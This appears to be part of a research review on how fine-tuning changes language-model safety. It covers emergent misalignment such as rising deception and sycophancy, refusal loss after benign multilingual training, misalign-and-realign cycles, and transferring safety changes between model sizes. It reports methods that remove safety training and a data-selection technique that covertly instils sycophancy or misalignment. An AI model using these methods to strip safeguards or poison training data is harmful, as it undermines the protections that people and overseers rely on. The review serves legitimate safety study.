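Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight aligned models on 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code or incorrect financial advice, that are known to cause misbehavior on unrelated topics. They then tested the models on questions outside the training data's subject. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed.

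They score each change as a fraction of the room left for it to grow:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The table averages their results over the eight models and gives two models for comparison.

| Behavior | Average shift | Ministral-3-14B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
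| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous content | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Deception had the largest shift in seven of the eight models. But the aligned models already gave deceptive answers 46–70% of the time, which makes this shift hard to interpret. If fine-tuning raised the log-odds of every misbehavior by 0.81, a behavior that started at 60% would rise to 77%, a shift of 0.43, while one that started at 1% would rise to 2.2%, a shift of only 0.01. Different starting rates could therefore explain much of the gap between deception and weapons help.

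Domingues and colleagues also leave refusals out of the calculation for deception, hallucination, discrimination and sycophancy, but count them as good responses for the other four behaviors.

The order also varies with the model and the data. Deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets. Many earlier studies report a single misalignment rate based on eight questions, but two fine-tuned models with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 or more in their shift on at least one of the eight behaviors.

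The benchmark results do not support a simple effect of model size. The average shift was 0.24 for Qwen3-8B, 0.20 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.22 for both Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. This is not a direct test of the rebound that Ji and colleagues measured, since the training data and behaviors were different. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset. Some differences between models may have other causes. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, which barely shifted.

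### The same refusals in different languages

Comparing languages keeps the type of request fixed while varying the amount of training. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to label refusals and flag unsafe answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

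| Language of the request | Refusals | Answers flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | −10.3 | +12.7 |
| Chinese | −8.1 | +4.4 |
| English | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Swahili (not in the training data) | −9.3 | +0.3 |

Flagged answers rose sharply only in Korean, and the changes in English and Swahili were too small to distinguish from zero. Refusals, however, fell almost as much in Swahili as in Korean. Losing refusals and giving harmful help are therefore separate changes, and a ranking of one may not match a ranking of the other. The Swahili figures are less certain because the classifier agreed less with human labels in that language.

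Removing all the Korean training examples made no detectable difference to the Korean result, which rules out poor Korean data as the cause. The classifier exaggerated the rise. Three native speakers who did not know which model had written each answer confirmed it, but found it only about 40–75% as large as the classifier had. On a second set of harmful requests, Nikkumbh and colleagues found no detectable difference between Korean and Chinese.

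In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) covered more models and languages. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before, but training it on languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English requests rose from 30% to 66% after training on English and to 77% after training on Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83% to 70% after training on English and to 37% after training on Hindi, although its general quality may also have deteriorated.

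Hawkins and colleagues checked whether safety changes correlated with the amount of text available online in each language. When they tested models in the language used for fine-tuning, compliance tended to increase more for languages with more text. The correlation was positive in all six models but statistically significant only in the two smallest Llama and Gemma models (0.84 and 0.70). No correlation was significant when they tested the models in English. The positive results fit Ji and colleagues' finding that more pre-training strengthens rebound, but they could also arise because a model has to know a language well to give a compliant answer in it.

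### Misaligning and realigning

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how well six fine-tuning methods remove safety and restore it. ORPO caused the largest loss of safety and was the only method that worked on Gemma-2-9B. DPO generally restored safety best, though it reduced the general ability of the Llama model they tested. It also recovered less safety in Llama models that LoRA or a variant of it had misaligned.

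Zhang and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the training objectives. ORPO trains a model both to imitate the preferred response and to favor it over the rejected one, whereas DPO only compares the two. They suggest that imitation works well for replacing uniform refusals, while comparison generalizes better from varied examples of safe behavior. However, they used different datasets for removing and restoring safety, so the asymmetry could come from the data as much as from the direction of training.

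The data also determined which kinds of harmful request a model answered. Before the harmful training, the four models differed in how safe they were across ten categories of request. Afterwards, their safety profiles were similar, and training on a different dataset produced a different profile. The profiles of realigned models also reflected their latest dataset. If earlier training set the order in which safety behaviors fail, that order should have depended less on the new data. Some of the similarity may be a ceiling effect, because several models were unsafe in nearly every category.

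Zhang and colleagues then alternated harmful and safety training on Llama-3.1-8B for five rounds. Both types of training gradually became less effective, so later rounds of harmful training left the model safer than earlier ones had, and later rounds of safety training left it less safe. Huang and colleagues would predict that the model learns faster each time it returns to the same data. Both could be true if the model relearns quickly but levels off sooner, although Zhang and colleagues measured only the results of each round, not the speed of learning.

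### Do distance, curvature or history predict the order?

How far fine-tuning moves a model is, on its own, a poor predictor of how much its safety behaviour changes. Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes to Tiny Aya's weights that were as large as those from fine-tuning. The random changes shifted the rate of flagged answers in Korean by at most 0.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the corresponding training run. Hawkins and colleagues found that distance between activations was no better a predictor. In two models, larger shifts in the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts went with a return towards the original compliance rate, and smaller shifts went with more refusals. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance. The other two models showed no consistent pattern.

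The distance between the aligned and base models' output distributions might better explain which behaviours return first. If safety training had barely changed how often a model deceives, the KL divergence between the two models would be small on prompts that test for deception, and deception might be the first behaviour to return. Testing this would require measuring how often the base model shows each behaviour, but Domingues and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with its aligned version. Their results therefore can't show whether the models were returning to old behaviour or learning something new.

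A curvature account predicts that a behaviour will change most when an update overlaps most with the weight directions that behaviour is sensitive to. It can explain why random weight changes did so little, since most directions barely affect the outputs. To predict which behaviours are undone first, researchers would need a separate Fisher matrix for each one. Guo and colleagues compared the curvature for refusals with the curvature for science questions, but they did not compare curvatures for different kinds of harm.

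Under the history account, behaviours with the least safety data relative to pre-training data should fail first. English probably has the most safety data, which could explain why it changed less than Korean in Tiny Aya. But by the same reasoning, Swahili should also have changed a great deal, yet its rate of flagged answers hardly changed. No study has compared these results with the amount of safety data for each language or type of harm.

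No study has computed the output divergence, the curvature or the overlap with the reversion direction separately for each of the eight behaviours. Researchers could test the accounts against each other by measuring all three on one model. Another test would be to train the model on harmless data for much longer. If training history is the main cause, each behaviour should level off near its rate in the base model, whereas curvature alone gives no reason for it to stop there.

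## Does a safety change learned in a small model carry over to a larger one?

Safety training costs more as models grow, so developers would save money if they could train a small model and apply the change to a large one. They cannot simply copy the weight delta, because the two models' matrices have different shapes. Activation directions usually can't be copied either, because larger models tend to have wider hidden states. Outputs are easier to match, because two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens. A developer can therefore compute the log-ratio of the small model's token probabilities after safety training to those before it, and add this to the large model's log-probabilities.

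### Adding a log-ratio to a larger model

The calculation multiplies each of the large base model's probabilities by the factor that safety training applied in the small model, then renormalizes:

transferred(y) ∝ large base(y) · small aligned(y) / small base(y)

In this table, the small pair comes from the three-response example, and the large base model complies 40% of the time.

| Response | Small base | Small aligned | Factor | Large base | Large after transfer |
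|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.1 | 2/3 | 6.67 | 0.2 | 0.783 |
| Deflect | 0.3 | 2/9 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.174 |
| Comply | 0.6 | 1/9 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.043 |

If training fully reached the tilt for a reward r in the small model, the factor for each response is exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the small model's normalizer. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we renormalize. The result is the large base model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized, which is what direct training would produce with the same reward and the same β. This holds however different the two base models are. If the large model needs a different β, we can correct for it by multiplying the log-ratio by the small model's β and dividing by the large model's β.

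If the small and large models would learn different rewards, the transferred model differs from the directly trained one by a further tilt, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of the difference between its two rewards, up to normalization. For example, if this difference is 1 larger for one of refusing and complying than for the other, the odds between them change by a factor of about 2.7.

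No program can sum over every possible response, so in practice these methods renormalize after each token. This makes the result inexact even when the reward and β match. In the version of the example where a response starts with either "No", which always leads to refusal, or "Well", safety training raised the small model's probability of "No" from 0.1 to 2/3, a factor of 6.67, and lowered the probability of "Well" from 0.9 to 1/3, a factor of 0.37. The large base model starts with "No" 20% of the time. Multiplying its probabilities by these factors gives 1.33 for "No" and 0.30 for "Well", so after renormalizing, the large model starts with "No" 82% of the time, compared with the exact figure of 78%.

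The error arises because a token's factor depends on what the base model would write after it. After "Well", the small base model complies two-thirds of the time and the large one half the time, so "Well" should get a smaller penalty in the large model.

This can become a safety problem when the large model is more capable. Suppose that after "Well", a small base model nearly always deflects because it can't give dangerous instructions, while a large one nearly always complies. Before training, both start with "No" 10% of the time. With the same rewards as before, direct training would make the large model start with "No" 80% of the time, but applying the small model's factors would raise this to only 50%. The large model would then comply about half the time instead of a fifth.

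### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the calculation, which they called emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They used it to study which abilities come from pre-training and which from fine-tuning. In one case, they combined the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model with the log-ratio between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions. They also tried the reverse, applying the log-ratio from a large pair of models to a small base model.

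The researchers scored each combination on a scale where 0 is the small fine-tuned model's performance and 1 is the large fine-tuned model's. Across three model families, combining a large base model with a small pair's log-ratio achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy but less of the gain in helpfulness. The reverse combination improved helpfulness more. GPT-4 did the scoring, and it agreed with human raters on whether an answer contained a factual error only 61% of the time. When the researchers carefully checked a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of cases.

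One of their experiments also measured harm. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two log-ratios in different proportions. The mixtures gave a better trade-off between being helpful and avoiding harmful responses when applied to the 70-billion-parameter base model than to the 7-billion-parameter one.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same arithmetic on logits and called it proxy tuning. Proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama-2 at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion, averaged over five measures. The table shows four of these measures for the larger model.

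| Measure | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school math | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| True and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The small chat model alone closes 91% of the gap on open-ended instructions and all of it on toxicity. The combination stayed as safe as the small model on the toxicity test, but using only the small model would have produced the same score. ToxiGen also tests whether a model continues a list of hateful statements, which is easier to avoid than giving dangerous help in response to a disguised request. A harder test would use harmful requests that only the large model can answer.

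Proxy tuning did not always improve on the small model. On one set of Python problems, the 70-billion-parameter base model solved 50.6% when combined with the log-ratio from the small model's code training. The small code model alone solved 53.6%, and a large model trained directly on code solved 67.6%.

### Combining several log-ratios

Mitchell and colleagues' mixtures work because rewards add in the exponent, and *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general method. If several models start from the same reference model and each reaches the tilt for its own reward, with the same β, we can take a weighted average of their log-probabilities and renormalize over whole responses. The result is the tilt for the same weighted average of their rewards. For example, if safety training multiplies the odds of refusing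 against complying by 36 and helpfulness training divides them by 4, combining the two models with equal weights multiplies the odds by the square root of 36/4, which is 3. The method extends to a family of f-divergence penalties, with the slope of f replacing the logarithm.

Shi and colleagues' method for combining models raised the overall reward on three objectives by 12.8% compared with averaging the models' weights. They prove that averaging weights cannot guarantee the best model, even when every starting model is optimal for its own reward. They also combined models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to nearly zero and improved three coding and reasoning scores by 8–33%. Models of different sizes cannot share a reference model, so the optimality result for their method does not cover that combination.

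Nothing in this arithmetic depends on whether a change is desirable, so it can carry unsafe changes as well as safe ones.

### Similar changes transfer better

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes that others had trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems, and added the resulting logit changes to larger base models. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 68.6%. Its score rose to 73.7% with the logit changes from the 1.5-billion model, 79.0% with those from the 7-billion model and 80.7% with those from the 14-billion model. Training the 32-billion model directly gave 81.3%.

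On average across six math benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter pair recovered 84.8% of the gain from direct training, and the 7-billion-parameter pair recovered 63.4%. But the same 7-billion-parameter pair recovered 83.9% of the gain in a 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not determine the result.

To explain the differences, Ouyang and colleagues ran each pair of models on the same 50 solutions, recorded the change in every token's logit at each step, and calculated the cosine between the changes at two sizes. Transfer recovered more of the gain when the cosine was higher. This fits the exact condition, which requires the log-ratios at the two sizes to match apart from a constant.

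The evidence comes from only a few pairs, and a prompt mismatch also affected the 1.5-billion-parameter change. Cosine is an imperfect measure of the match because it ignores length. A log-ratio and its double have a cosine of 1, but doubling would raise the factor on the odds of refusal from 36 to 1,296. Cosine also changes when the same constant is added to every entry, which has no effect on the output probabilities. For example, adding 3 to each entry of (1, −1) gives (4, 2), which produces the same probabilities, yet the cosine between the two is only 0.32.

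Reinforcement learning for math may be especially easy to transfer. When Ouyang and colleagues fed the trained models' solutions to the corresponding base models, the base models' top prediction matched the next token more than 95% of the time. They tested math and code but not safety.

### Tests on harmful requests

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides a more direct test. It used proxy tuning as a baseline for its own method, steering the Qwen2.5-7B base model with instruction-tuned models of two sizes. The table shows how often an automatic judge rated the responses safe.

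| Benchmark | 7B base alone | Steered by 0.5B model | Steered by 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.4% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| HarmBench, standard | 47.3% | 62.3% | 88.6% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 40.3% | 53.2% | 87.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 30.5% | 50.9% | 70.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 20.1% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Some safety carried over from a model one-fourteenth the size of the target. The small model improved every score, but by only 17–64% as much as the 7-billion-parameter model, which was the same size as the target. The scores for the base model alone are probably too high, because the judges count incoherent answers as safe.

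The small model may also have learned a cruder reward. With Chawla and colleagues' method, steering by the 0.5-billion-parameter model led to refusals of 62.8% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 41.1% for the larger model. If a small model refuses because of alarming words and a large one would learn to consider what the user wants, their rewards differ and the condition for exact transfer is not met.

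ALIGNBEAM averages the probabilities from a small aligned model and a larger model for each of the first few tokens. It generates three continuations this way, and a small judge model chooses the safest. Because it doesn't subtract a small base model's output, it transfers the small aligned model's behavior instead of the change that safety training made. The two models don't need a shared vocabulary, because ALIGNBEAM converts the small model's 50 most likely tokens to text and encodes that text again for the larger model. When the two models come from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no single-token equivalent, and the default version drops them.

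The Llama-3.1-70B base model's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 16.4% to 87.3% when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided it. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful also rose, from 8.2% to 30.2%. The guide's safety training explains only part of such gains on AdvBench. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model's refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5% to 94.4%, but a guide without safety training still raised it to 69.4%.

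Chawla and colleagues also tested an even simpler baseline, which started every response from the 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed refusal. The judge rated 99.0% of its AdvBench responses as safe, compared with 98.3% for ALIGNBEAM. Base models can already continue a refusal, so a high score on direct requests may require transferring only a few opening words. ALIGNBEAM's gain was much smaller on WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts hide the harmful request, with refusals rising from 13.3% to 19.7%.

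Researchers could test whether the change itself transfers by giving models of several sizes the same safety training, then comparing their log-ratios on the same harmful responses. Those responses should include partial answers as well as openings, because a small and a large model might start refusals the same way but differ in whether they stop halfway through a harmful answer.

### Why would two models change in the same way?

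For whole responses, exact transfer requires only a shared reward. Using the same preference data at both sizes might provide one, if both models learn the same thing from it. Token-by-token transfer also works better when the base models would continue a text in similar ways, and some evidence suggests they do. In Picozzi's ten models, distances between output distributions matched more closely across models (0.88) than distances between mid-layer activations did (0.62). To compare models with different tokenizers more fairly, he also replaced each next-token distribution with a distribution over the first byte of the following text, which gave an agreement of 0.91 across tokenizers.

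This agreement is limited evidence for transfer, because Picozzi compared which contexts get similar predictions from each model, and two models can match on that while predicting different tokens. Suppose two models were identical except that one had the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" swapped in every context. The distances between distributions would be the same in both models, but applying a log-ratio from one to the other would raise the probability of the wrong token. Real models do not differ this much, but even those with the same tokenizer differed substantially on individual contexts. Similar base models also may not respond to safety training in the same way.

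*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduces logit-linear selection, which starts with a system prompt that describes a trait, such as flattering the user, and a set of ordinary preference pairs. The method scores each pair by how much the system prompt raises a model's log-probability of the preferred response, minus how much it raises that of the rejected one. If the increases are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.2. Keeping only the high-scoring pairs produces a dataset that favors the trait, even if no example mentions it.

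Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used the method to select pairs from a public preference dataset. Training on these pairs made models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effect carried over to different student models, so a log-ratio measured in one model had identified data that changed others in the same way. Lecture notes from MIT explain this transfer using the low logit rank of language models, described earlier. They treat fine-tuning as movement in a representation space that models share, so many weak correlations in the data can add up to a visible change in behavior.

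Because the trait passes through text, the models don't need a common vocabulary or width, but the kind of text appears to matter. In experiments reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a model with a favorite animal generated sequences of numbers, and training on these sequences did not reliably pass the preference to models with a different base model. The preference did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

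### Transferring activation directions

Moving a direction between models requires a map from one model's hidden states to the other's, because each model's coordinates are arbitrary, even when the widths match. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, built such maps for six models from four families, with widths from 2,560 to 4,096. For each pair, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used it to move linear probes from one model to the other.

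A probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For detecting unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that mixes safe and unsafe requests, the transferred probes scored 0.97, and probes trained on the target model scored 0.98. Transfer was weaker for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, where the transferred probes scored 0.71 and probes trained on the target model scored 0.78. This is partly because the models often changed their answers on different prompts, which limits how well a direction from one model can predict another's behavior.

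More flexible maps matched the models' activations on neutral sentences more closely than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but the probes they carried over performed worse. These maps shrink some directions much more than others, which distorted the probes. This is consistent with the finding in *RAST*, because Ouyang and colleagues measured the similarity of the change they wanted to transfer, while the fit on neutral sentences measures only general similarity between two models.

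Recognizing a harmful prompt is also easier than changing the response to it. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated states or weights back into the target model, but the results did not meet the criteria they had set in advance.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports more success with two models of the same width, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The method extracts a safety direction from a model's activations and uses it to make a rank-one change to the weights. Swapping the two models' directions made both models safer with no significant loss of ability, and the smaller model became safer with the larger one's direction than with its own. The paper leaves open why directions from separate models should be interchangeable without a rotation. Both models had already had safety training, so the experiment strengthened existing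 refusals and did not create them in a base model.

### Transferring weight deltas

Weight deltas are the hardest to move between sizes, because each matrix must have the same shape in both models and the networks' internal coordinates must correspond. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by transferring deltas between variants of one model. They removed about half the layers from a base model and trained the resulting smaller model, the student, to copy the original. They then added the weight change from this training to students cut in the same way from instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the base model. This often worked about as well as training each student separately.

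To find out when it works, they trained the other students directly and compared each one's weight change with the base student's:

| Variants | Cosine between weight changes | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and OLMo models that can answer without written reasoning | 0.73–0.75 | Reliable |
| Qwen and OLMo reasoning models | 0.57–0.64 | Partly reliable |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 | Unreliable |

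The changes had similar lengths in every case, so they differed mainly in direction. At a cosine of 0.75, 56% of one change's squared length lies along the other, compared with only 9% at 0.30. The pattern is the same as in *RAST*, but this evidence comes from seven variants and concerns recovery after layers are removed. Zhou and colleagues did not test refusals or move a delta between students of different sizes.

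Developers cannot yet use either similarity measure to predict whether a transfer will work. Calculating the cosine between the transferred change and the target's own change requires training the target model directly, which transfer is supposed to avoid. Developers could use less compute by comparing safety changes across several small model sizes and checking whether the changes become more alike as the models grow.
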